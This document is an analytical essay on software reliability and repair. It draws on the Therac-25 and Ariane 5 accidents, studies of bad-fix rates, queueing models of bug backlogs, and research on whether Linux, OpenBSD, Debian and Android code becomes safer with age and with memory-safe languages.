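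The values that caused the failure never occurred on Ariane 4, so even a thousand more successful flights of that rocket would have added no evidence about Ariane 5. Lions and the board concluded that engineers should presume software faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. The Ariane programme had presumed software correct until it was shown to be faulty.

### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. There was no official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

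The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam roughly 100 times as strong, which strikes a metal target and passes through a filter before it reaches the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment, and a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position could kill the patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, reused some of the Therac-20's code in the new machine but replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

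Two of the patients were at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 people in two years. In March and April 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The program could register data entry as complete before she had made the change. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Both patients died. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure until the hospital's physicist explained that they had to enter the data quickly.

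The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Leveson and Turner report that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students began to use it, and then not for months. The physicist there, Frank Borger, eventually linked the blown fuses to the students' "creative methods of editing". The failure rate depended on who was using the machine. The students harmed nobody, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

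Two assumptions therefore no longer held by the time of the Tyler accidents. Operators had become faster than the program could handle, and the hardware that used to make the fault harmless was gone. A failure rate would not show the loss of the interlocks, because a blown fuse and a fatal overdose each count as one failure. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company took this as proof that it was safe. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

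### Mistaken requirements

In the Patriot and Ariane cases, the programmers had largely built what the requirements called for, but the requirements described a different situation. Robyn Lutz, who worked on spacecraft software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found the same problem on a larger scale. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) classified 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the assembled systems of the Voyager and Galileo probes. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

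Lutz's sample exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because earlier tests of individual modules had presumably caught many plain coding mistakes, leaving fewer to find. The errors were also found before launch, so they don't show directly what fails in use. But Leveson and Turner reach a similar conclusion about accidents. They think most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle conditions in the software's environment, and they consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors at all.

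A programmer cannot find a fault by comparing the code with its specification if both contain it. To find and repair it, someone has to compare the specification with the new use, and in these cases nobody did so in time.

### Can testers cover the combinations in advance?

A more optimistic view starts from how few conditions it usually takes to trigger a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), a study by researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, counted these conditions using reports about several kinds of software. In recalled medical devices, a single condition was enough to trigger 66% of the failures, and one or two were enough for 97%. For a web browser, the figures were 29% and 76%. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions at once.

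If this holds generally, testers do not have to guess which unusual situation will cause trouble. A program with ten on–off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair of settings. Covering all eight combinations of every three settings takes 13 tests. Programs with more settings need more tests, but still far fewer than they have configurations.

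The accidents support the claim that a small number of conditions can trigger a failure. The Patriot failure required a long running time and a fast target. The Ariane 5 failure required only a high horizontal velocity, and the inquiry board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The Therac-25 failure at Tyler occurred when the operator quickly changed from X-ray to electron mode.

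The method cannot supply the list of conditions and their values. Someone at the Patriot office would have had to list 100 hours as a running time to test, when everyone there believed that batteries ran for much less. The Ariane partners had deliberately excluded the values that mattered. AECL's testers would have needed to treat typing speed as an input. Another fault in the Therac-25 skipped a position check on every 256th pass through a setup routine, when a one-byte counter rolled over to zero. No list of treatment settings would have included that counter. The list also becomes harder to write as the range of uses widens, which is a particular difficulty with general-purpose AI.

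The NIST percentages may also somewhat overstate the share of failures that involve only a few conditions, since a failure that takes five coinciding conditions is rarer and harder to diagnose, and so less likely to appear in a report that researchers can classify. Testing combinations still seems well worth doing, because it catches unexpected combinations of expected conditions, which account for a large share of failures. For conditions that nobody expects, the example of the Chicago students suggests the cruder remedy of letting people who do not know the proper way to use a machine try it somewhere safe.

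### Attackers as users

An attacker's profile consists of inputs that other users avoid. Suppose an invitation title long enough to overwrite the phone's memory turns up by accident once in ten billion uses of the calendar app. If an attacker sends one every time, the ratio R is ten billion, so the limit on how far a new profile can raise the failure rate is too high to be useful.

Tests drawn from the operational profile would need about ten billion runs on average to find this fault. Attackers can also look for another way in when a patch closes one, so fixing half of the vulnerabilities may not halve the number of successful attacks, and may only make each attack harder to prepare.

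AI tools now search on a large scale for inputs that nobody anticipated. On November 5, 2026, the developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that much other software relies on, received 45 vulnerability reports from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tools tend to find problems that "no user ever ran into", whereas people usually report a bug because curl has just done something they did not want.

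The curl team judged that 41 of the 45 reports described real problems. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat reduced the number accepted. Even so, most of these faults appear to be of little use to an attacker and hardly noticeable to anyone else. Fixing them leaves fewer faults in curl but hardly changes how often it fails for its users. Stenberg welcomes such reports in principle, but says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

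## How often do repairs fail or create new bugs?

Repairs take days or months, and some leave the fault in place or add another. The simplest reliability growth models, however, assume that repairs are instant and perfect.

### From a report to an installed fix

A repair usually starts with a report from a user or a testing tool. Someone then has to triage the report, which means deciding whether it describes a real fault, whether the fault is already on the list and how urgent it is. Duplicates can take up much of this work. A tool called syzkaller tests the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Yuhang Wu, in research at Northwestern University, credits syzkaller with finding 3,736 kernel bugs in three years, but adds that nearly half of the reports were duplicates.

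The developers then try to reproduce the failure. If they can't, they have little to work from, as AECL's engineers found when they typed too slowly to trigger the Therac-25 overdose. Once they can reproduce it, they look for the cause, but they may stop too early. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), which draws on the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explains that a fault appears as a local failure but often has effects across the whole system. A quick repair fixes the local failure and misses the rest. The repairer usually did not write the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee.

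Other developers may then review the change. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 6,946 kernel bugs reported by syzbot, which runs syzkaller automatically, and describes how kernel developers repeatedly revise a fix on mailing lists before accepting it. This delays the fix, but reviewers can catch mistakes before they reach users. Testing can catch more, but Brooks thinks developers need to rerun nearly every old test after each fix, which is expensive.

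Finally, the makers have to release the fix and users have to install it. The Army had a corrected Patriot program, but it reached the battery at Dhahran the day after the Scud attack there.

*Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs* (An, Khomh and Adams, 2014) distinguishes two ways a bug can need more than one fix. Developers may reopen the closed report to replace a fix that failed, or they may need several changes to fix the bug completely.

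### What makes a fix bad

Programmers often check a fix by rerunning the program on the input that failed, and move on if it now works. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, explain why this is not enough. Many inputs may trigger the same fault, and the coverage of a fix is the set of those inputs that the program now handles correctly. Its disruption is the set of other inputs on which the fix has made the program go wrong. An ideal fix covers every triggering input and disrupts nothing. (Retraining a machine-learned system can also disrupt behaviour that was fine before.)

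Their example comes from Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code. Rhino lacked a feature that lets a JavaScript program specify what should happen when it calls a method that does not exist. In the first fix, the programmer left out one kind of call and admitted in a code comment to having "no idea what to do" about it. The second fix handled that call but caused a regression, breaking something that had worked before. The third fix worked. The final patch was under 100 lines long, but reaching it took three months.

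*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a Linux security fix as incomplete if it misses some of the original defects, repairs them improperly or adds new ones. Handling all the inputs that trigger a fault is especially important for security. A fix that handles 99% of them may remove nearly all of the failures in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose inputs from the remaining 1%.

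### How common are bad fixes?

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve several parts of a program running at once and often depend on exact timing, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

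Gu and colleagues instead read the comments on bug reports that developers had closed and later reopened, to find out why. In three projects, developers had reopened between 4% and 7.25% of all bugs, and bad fixes were the reason in 66% to 80% of those cases. Multiplying the two figures for each project gives the share of all bugs that were reopened because of a bad fix, roughly 3% to 5%. The paper's headline figure of 9% is for the whole bug database of the Apache Foundation, a large open-source organisation. It includes 830 duplicate reports and falls to 6.3% without them.

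These percentages are lower than Yin's partly because they are shares of all reported bugs, including bugs that nobody fixed, and because they include a bad fix only if somebody reopened the report. Gu and colleagues say that their method undercounts bad fixes by an unknown amount.

Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, report a much higher rate, with nearly 40% of changes made to fix faults leading to further faults. Their earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, reports the same result and explains the method. They analysed 72,258 changes to files in one part of a telephone switching system, and counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. This method could count a change as faulty when the fault was already there, and could miss faults the change caused elsewhere in the program.

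The 40% figure is probably too high. It seems to come from a chart of lines that developers changed more than once, which would leave out every repair that nobody changed again. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. About half of all changes involved fewer than ten lines and 95% fewer than 50, but the chance of an error reached about 50% only for changes of more than 500 lines. Fixes would have to be far riskier than other changes of the same size to average 40%.

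The finding about very small changes looks more reliable. Purushothaman and Perry tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong, and found that fewer than 4% introduced a fault.

Most other estimates are lower than Yin's. Wu estimates that about 6% of Linux kernel patches are incorrect. A blog post, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), quotes the software consultant Capers Jones as saying that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the figure has passed 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. Brooks estimated that a repair has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another defect, but he gave no data. The bottom of his range matches the worse results for operating systems, but apart from the doubtful 40%, only the figure for concurrency bugs is near the top.

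### The cost of bad fixes

Suppose that each fix adds r faults on average, or leaves the old one in place, which comes to the same thing. Fixing N faults then leaves r × N faults. Fixing those leaves r² × N, and so on. The total number of fixes needed is

- N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r)

The table applies this to a program with 100 faults, and assumes that every bad fix leaves exactly one fault behind.

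| r | Where the rate comes from | Fixes needed to clear 100 faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | Jones's average | 108 |
| 0.15 | Yin and colleagues, low end | 118 |
| 0.24 | Yin and colleagues, high end | 132 |
| 0.40 | Purushothaman and Perry | 167 |
| 0.50 | Brooks, high end | 200 |
| 0.90 | Invented | 1,000 |

If r reached 1, each repair would only replace one fault with another, and the work would never end. The measured rates are all well below 1. Even at Brooks's most pessimistic estimate, developers would need twice as many fixes as there were original faults, but they would still finish if nobody added new code.

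Long runs of bad fixes should also be uncommon. If every fix had an independent 15% chance of going wrong, only about 2% of repairs would begin with two bad fixes in a row. The real figure may be higher, because code that was hard to fix once is probably hard to fix again. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which the fix for one regression causes another.

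Repairs can raise the failure rate even while reducing the number of faults, because a new fault may cause failures more often than the one it replaces. Suppose a fault in the calendar app causes one failure per 100 million reminders, and fixing it has a 15% chance of adding a fault that causes one failure per million reminders. For every 100 million reminders, the fix removes one failure and adds 15 on average. The makers would probably notice the new fault quickly, but they would have done better to leave the old one alone. This supports Adams's advice against preventive patching of mature software.

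### Does repair make a system harder to repair?

Brooks expected repairs to become less effective as a program ages. He argued that every repair tends to damage the program's structure, so programmers spend more and more of their time on flaws that earlier fixes introduced, until the fixing "ceases to gain any ground". In the formula, r would rise towards 1.

Brooks drew on Belady and Lehman's research into OS/360. In *A model of large program development* (1976), they analysed 21 sets of observations from the system's successive releases. OS/360 grew by about 200 modules, or program parts, per release. Staff worked on about 11 modules a day throughout, despite changes in tools, methods and staffing. But the share of modules needing work rose, on the curve they fitted, from 14% at the start to 67% by the twenty-first release.

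Together, these trends imply that release 10 required work on about 720 modules, or 65 days at the usual pace, while release 20 required work on about 2,950, or 268 days. Belady and Lehman concluded that a system becomes more disordered over time unless people work specifically to prevent it. They also found that when maintenance teams worked faster, they tended to change a larger share of the system. They took this as a sign that the teams were removing the symptoms of faults rather than the causes.

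To explain the growing disorder, Belady and Lehman proposed a model that sorts faults by their history. Some faults date from the original design, while others come from repairs to those faults, from repairs to the repairs, and so on. The number of possible histories doubles with each round of repair, so they argue that the system becomes more complex even if the number of faults stays the same. This part of their case seems weak, because the doubling follows from how the model labels faults. By the twentieth round there are 524,288 possible histories, and in a system with 1,000 faults, nearly all of those histories would match no fault.

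The OS/360 data are better evidence, but they do not show r rising, because the fitted trends cover size, time and modules worked on, not how many repairs went wrong. Belady and Lehman concede that the share of modules worked on is an inadequate measure of complexity. That share would also rise if later releases contained more ambitious new features.

Lehman later developed these ideas into eight laws of software evolution. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested all eight on nine open-source programs, using 705 releases spanning a combined 108 years. Only two laws held for every program: that software in use keeps changing, and that it keeps growing. For each of the other six, including the law of increasing complexity, either some programs violated the law or the result depended on how the researchers defined its terms.

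Neamtiu and colleagues also review earlier tests, which had mixed results. The PostgreSQL database showed signs of growing complexity, while the evidence for the Linux kernel was inconclusive. Godfrey and Tu found that Linux's size grew with the square of time, which contradicts Lehman's law that a project's rate of work stays constant.

The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because it makes an exception for systems whose developers work to keep them orderly. If a program's complexity stays flat, a defender of the law can say that the developers must have done this work. Neamtiu and colleagues also chose programs with long histories and active maintainers, so their sample leaves out any program that was abandoned because it had become too complex. Still, the results show that a program can remain manageable after decades of repair.

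### Waiting for repair

Even if every fix works, reports may have to wait for somebody to deal with them. The simplest model of a queue has one repair team, which takes reports in the order they arrive. Reports arrive at random, and the time each repair takes varies randomly around an average. If the team can fix c reports a week and a new ones arrive, the average time from report to fix is 1/(c − a) weeks. For a team that can fix ten a week:

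| New reports per week | Average time to fix | Average number of open reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Delays become long well before the team reaches its limit of ten reports a week, because reports come in bursts and the team can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. With plenty of spare capacity, the team clears a burst in days, but with almost none, the effects last for months. When more than ten reports arrive each week, the backlog grows by the excess, so a jump in discoveries like that of 2026 can overwhelm a team that was coping before.

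Bad fixes add to the queue because someone eventually has to repair the faults they leave. If eight new reports arrive each week and r is 0.15, the team has 8/(1 − 0.15), or about 9.4, repairs to make each week, and the average time for each repair rises from half a week to 1.7 weeks. If r is 0.2, which is within the range that Yin and colleagues measured, the team has ten repairs to make each week, and the delay grows without limit.

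More realistic models allow for several repairers or for fixing serious faults first. Fixing serious faults first shortens the wait for those but lengthens it for the rest, because the team's capacity is limited. Nafreen and colleagues, who review these models, found no statistical evidence in their NASA records that the project had prioritized defects this way.

*A Statistical Analysis of Defects in Debian and Strategies for Improving Quality* (Michlmayr and Senyard, 2006) followed 77 core Debian packages from April 2001 to October 2003. The number of unresolved reports, including feature requests, rose from 1,689 to 2,615. The number of developers stayed roughly the same, and new reports slowed to about 54 a week after a busier 2001. But the share of reports that developers resolved within ten months fell over three successive periods, from 76% to 68% and then 61%.

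The backlog grew by only about seven reports a week, roughly one in eight of those that arrived, but over 30 months that increased it by more than half. The average time to fix a bug did not reflect this growth because it included only reports that developers had resolved. It was 58 days in the first period, 44 in the second and 62 in the third, with no clear trend.

Security faults in open-source packages also seem to be lasting longer. In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) examined 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025. The average time a vulnerability survived before being fixed rose over that period, by 85% according to their abstract and 95% according to their introduction. This lifespan includes the time before anyone discovers the vulnerability, so neither figure shows that repair became slower. If researchers find more old vulnerabilities,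 the average rises even if developers fix each one the day they hear of it.

### Fixes that do not reach users

Many projects maintain several versions of a program at once. Developers usually fix a bug first in the main version, which will become the next release, and then have to copy the fix into older versions still in use. This is called backporting, and developers sometimes forget or never get round to it.

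Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searches for such gaps. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he describes open-source projects that had fixed a vulnerability in the main version but not in the latest release. By his own account, his scans have turned up thousands of results. The number of serious vulnerabilities among them may be much smaller.

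Nisimi says that the developers usually knew they were fixing a security problem, and that the commit message often cited a public security advisory. He blames the way projects organise the work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so they have to decide where each fix should go. Small teams tend to concentrate on new features, and even teams that have a label for fixes to backport may forget to use it. A release that doesn't get the fix is then in more danger than before, because anyone can learn what the fault is from the project's public history.

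Users remain exposed if they don't install a fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a vulnerability in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, used that vulnerability to lock files on unpatched computers around the world.

Owners have reasons to delay installing a patch. Installing it may mean shutting down a machine that people need, and the patch itself may be faulty. But if the patch fixes a vulnerability, waiting becomes riskier once the patch is released, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability.

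## Do large systems become more reliable as they age?

The simple theory of repair rarely applies to large programs, because their makers keep adding code, some fixes go wrong, and others reach users late. Several groups of researchers have followed real systems for years to see whether they improve anyway. Most found that code gets better as it ages. But a program that keeps growing always contains some new code, so it may not improve as a whole.

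These studies count faults or vulnerabilities, not failures per hour of use, so they are only indirect evidence about reliability.

### Linux from 1994 to 2011

In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues searched every version of Linux they studied in the same way, so that changes in search effort would not distort their counts. They used twelve checkers, programs that read source code without running it and look for violations of a rule, such as using memory that the program has already given up. The checkers found about 1,000 faults in 21 versions of the Linux kernel from a seven-year period.

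They then sorted the files in the latest version by age into four equal groups. The newest group had up to twice the error rate of the oldest, where the error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of places where a programmer could have made one. An error lasted 1.8 years on average. However, as the code they checked grew from 105,000 lines to 1.6 million, the number of errors generally rose.

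Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, rebuilt most of the checkers and applied them to every main release from December 2003 to July 2011. The trend had changed:

| Period | Code | Faults of these kinds | Faults per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994–2001 | grew 17-fold | grew 33-fold | roughly doubled |
| 2003–2011 | grew 2.6-fold | grew by 12.5% | fell by 57% |

Developers were adding these faults faster than before, but in many releases they removed more than they added. For example, the btrfs file system had 36 faults when it entered the kernel in 2009, and 6 were left in the release of July 2011.

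The kernel's maintainers had slightly more of these faults to deal with in 2011 than in 2003, but an individual user was probably better off. Much of the kernel consists of drivers, which control particular devices, and any one computer runs only a few of them. If a computer used about as much kernel code in 2011 as in 2003, the code it used in 2011 had less than half as many of these faults.

The failure rate may have fallen further than the fault count. Faults likely to cause a crash or a hang in normal operation had the shortest lives, as little as a year on average, compared with 2.9 years for all the faults. Developers seem to have put more effort into faults that caused obvious trouble.

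These results may not hold for other kinds of fault, which may have declined less if nobody had publicised them. The 2001 study drew attention to the same mistakes that Palix and colleagues later counted, and several tools for finding them had appeared since. Drivers, for example, once had error rates up to seven times those of the rest of the kernel, but by late 2006 their fault rate was about average. Palix and colleagues credit the attention that drivers received more than the tools, which they think had only a small effect.

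### Why older code has fewer faults

Graves, Karr and colleagues found a similar effect of age in part of a telephone switching system (*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, 1998). They studied 80 modules containing 1.5 million lines of code, which a few hundred developers had changed about 130,000 times. They used each module's history up to March 1994 to predict the number of faults reported in it over the next two years. Among modules with the same number of past changes, those whose code was on average a year older had about a third fewer faults. The expected number of faults was proportional to the number of past changes, and adding module length to the model did not usefully improve its predictions.

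In Graves and colleagues' most successful model, every change to a module adds some risk of faults, and that risk fades by about half every year. The rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 78% per year. When they fitted the model to a single year in the middle of the period, the risk almost vanished within months, a discrepancy they found troubling. Only 15% of the faults came from the field, and the rest came from releases still in development, so the study is better evidence about the faults developers encounter than about those customers encounter.

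Repair is only one possible reason for the effect of age. Graves and colleagues expected code that survives a long time to be well written, which would make old code better even if nobody had repaired it. Developers also remove some faults by deleting the code that contains them. In Linux, 12% of the faults that disappeared did so because somebody removed the whole file.

This kind of accidental removal does not reach all code. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) measured how much code developers changed over successive versions of Firefox and two other open-source projects. It fitted the results with an exponential curve that levels off at the share of lines developers will ever change. For Firefox, that share was 78% for C++ code but only 32% for JavaScript. A fault in the remaining lines stays there until somebody finds it,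 and the longer a fault has been in the code, the less likely routine revision is to remove it. This may help explain why Mozilla found bugs 15 and 20 years old in Firefox in 2026.

### How a system can stand still while its old code improves

Suppose new code adds 100 faults to a program each year, and people find and fix a fifth of the existing faults each year. After ten years, about 11 of the 100 faults from any one year remain. But the program's total settles at 500, because at that point people fix 100 faults a year, as many as new code adds. Someone who studied only one year's code would therefore see steady improvement even while the program's total stayed the same.

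In a program that grows by a constant percentage, the outcome depends on how fast it grows. Let L be the number of lines, g their growth rate, d the number of faults in each new line, and λ the rate at which faults disappear. The number of faults F then changes at the rate

- g × L × d − λ × F

and the number of faults per line settles at

- d × g/(g + λ)

A fast-growing program has more faults per line because more of its code is new. Once the number of faults per line levels off, the total number of faults grows in proportion to the code, even though each piece of code is improving.

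This may explain much of the fall in faults per line in Linux. The code grew at a rate of about 0.40 a year between 1994 and 2001, but only about 0.13 between 2003 and 2011. If faults last 2.9 years on average, λ is about 0.34. Faults per line would then settle at 54% of the level in new code with the faster growth, and about 27% with the slower growth. Slower growth alone could therefore halve the number of faults per line, which is most of the 57% fall that Palix and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough, since Linux had probably not settled at either level, but it shows that faults per line can fall a long way even if programmers are no more careful than before.

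### Do vulnerabilities become rarer?

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether vulnerabilities become rarer even in the old code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) quotes the security analyst Dan Geer on why this matters. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix makes a program noticeably safer, but if they are dense, one more fix is "essentially irrelevant to security".

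In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla found no convincing decline in the rate at which vulnerabilities were discovered in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports for Red Hat 6.2 did decline, but he noted other possible explanations. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given piece of software over long periods. If the rate is constant, finding vulnerabilities might even do harm, because publishing them exposes unpatched machines to attack.

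A year later Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code to find when each had first appeared. They called code from before the first release in their study foundational. After seven and a half years, at least 61% of OpenBSD's lines of code were still foundational.

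Each release lasted about six months. Adding up their counts in groups of five releases gives three periods of about two and a half years:

| Releases | Vulnerabilities in foundational code | Vulnerabilities in newer code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 18 | 33 |

Between the earliest and latest periods, vulnerability reports fell by 62% in the foundational code and by 35% in the whole system. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of the decline in foundational code, but the decline was slow. The median foundational vulnerability lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began.

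They chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. If its vulnerabilities had not become rarer, those in less careful projects presumably would not have either. But a decline in OpenBSD does not show that vulnerabilities become rarer elsewhere.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630 vulnerabilities. They concluded that both programs had become more secure over time, but that current developers were not necessarily writing more secure code than their predecessors. Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size as OpenBSD, although they lasted less time on average.

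A study of Debian found the opposite. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported in Debian's packages between 2001 and 2016, and the yearly number was rising. Debian had grown from 8,500 installable packages in its 2002 release to 52,000 in 2017, but the number of vulnerabilities per affected package was rising too.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked at a single release, Wheezy, from its publication in May 2013 until November 2017. The number of vulnerabilities affecting it rose somewhat over that period. Some figures are upper limits, because for about a year the records did not separate Wheezy's vulnerabilities from those of the next release. Still, they found no sign of a decline, and compared the search for vulnerabilities to cutting the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little.

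### How much of the disagreement comes from search effort

Mixing old code with new explains some of these differences. Debian's yearly totals include thousands of packages that did not exist in 2001, so they could rise even if every old package were improving. But it does not explain the results for Wheezy or Rescorla's results for particular operating system versions, because there was little new code in those cases.

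Search effort could explain both. If the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls by a fifth while people search a quarter harder, the number of reports stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A sudden increase in effort can even make an improving program look worse. In the earlier example, a program has 500 faults and people fix a fifth of them each year. If they start fixing two fifths, the yearly number of fixes jumps from 100 to 200 and then drifts back to 100, while the number of faults falls from 500 towards 250.

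Reports of vulnerabilities in version 5 of the programming language PHP rose from about four a quarter to about ten after PHP 7 was released. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that the launch attracted people looking for mistakes in the new code, who found old ones instead. Of the 93 vulnerabilities that affected PHP 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 were also in PHP 5. Java did not show the same jump, but it had even older vulnerabilities. Of the 38 reported in Java 8 during half of 2017, 31 also affected Java 6, which had entered Debian's testing collection in 2008.

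A new program may also have few reported vulnerabilities only because nobody has learned to attack it yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the time between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon. They found that its length depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system, and much less on the quality of the code. Code reused from earlier products was a major source of vulnerabilities, as one would expect if attackers already knew it.

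Few studies can correct for effort because hardly anyone records it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find and fix more vulnerabilities, or that more reports bring in more people. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort because, as they acknowledge, vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched or for how long, so the decline in reports for OpenBSD's old code could partly reflect a loss of interest in searching it.

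Comparing old and new code during the same period, when the same people were searching both, reduces this problem. Over the last five OpenBSD releases in the study, foundational code made up about 63% of the lines but had 15 of the 33 vulnerabilities, about half as many per line as the newer code. The numbers are small, and searchers may have preferred the newer code, which included features especially important for security. But the ratio is close to the twofold difference that Chou and colleagues found between the newest and oldest files in Linux, using checkers that searched everything equally.

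Later data on lifetimes also suggest that old vulnerabilities become fewer over time. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average, from roughly two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, on which a four-year average means that half of any batch is gone in 2.8 years. The estimate covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so a large reserve of undiscovered ones would not affect the average.

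Overall, the evidence suggests that a fixed body of code becomes safer as people repair it, at least for the kinds of mistakes they know how to look for. The Debian results are compatible with this if the effort spent searching for bugs increased quickly enough, which seems likely. They also show that old software can continue to produce a steady flow of bug reports for many years, so age alone is a poor guarantee of safety.

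### Preventing faults instead of repairing them

If old code improves while new code keeps adding faults, it makes sense to intervene in the new code, for example by writing it in a language that rules out certain mistakes. In C and C++, which most operating systems and browsers are written in, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, as the calendar app does when it receives an overlong invitation title. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Java or Python, normally prevents this, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it at the faulty write.

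Preventing a bug avoids most of the difficulties of repairing one, because nobody has to find the fault, risk a bad fix, or install an update.

Google's Android phone operating system is the best-known test. Around 2019, its developers began writing more new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. According to Google, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities reported each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. These vulnerabilities made up 76% of Android's total in 2019, 24% in 2024, and less than 20% in 2025. The fall in the count is stronger evidence than the fall in the share, because the share would also fall if other vulnerabilities became more common.

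Google's explanation, in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), relies on old code having fewer vulnerabilities as it ages. Its engineers calculate from average vulnerability lifetimes that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure is based on lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022, and the higher one on those seen in Android and Chromium, which imply an average of about 2.5 years. If new code had added no memory-safety vulnerabilities after 2019, ageing would have reduced the yearly count from 223 to about 105 by 2022 with a four-year average lifetime, or to about 67 with a 2.5-year one. The actual count was 85, so the fall was about as large as the explanation predicts, although changes in search effort could have affected it.

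In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google reports that about five million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which its developers caught before release. That is less than a thousandth of the rate per line in Android's C and C++ code. The difference seems too large to be explained by either the shorter time people have had to search the Rust code or the possibly greater care of teams that choose Rust. Google also withdrew larger changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, which suggests that Rust reduces ordinary faults too.

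New code in general does not seem to have improved in this way. For *Securing the world's software* (2021), GitHub, which hosts many of the world's open-source programs, ran the same automatic checker on every change made over five years to several thousand popular open-source projects. A line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. The checker's warnings are only a proxy for real vulnerabilities, but GitHub searched all the years equally, so more thorough searching of later code cannot have hidden an improvement.

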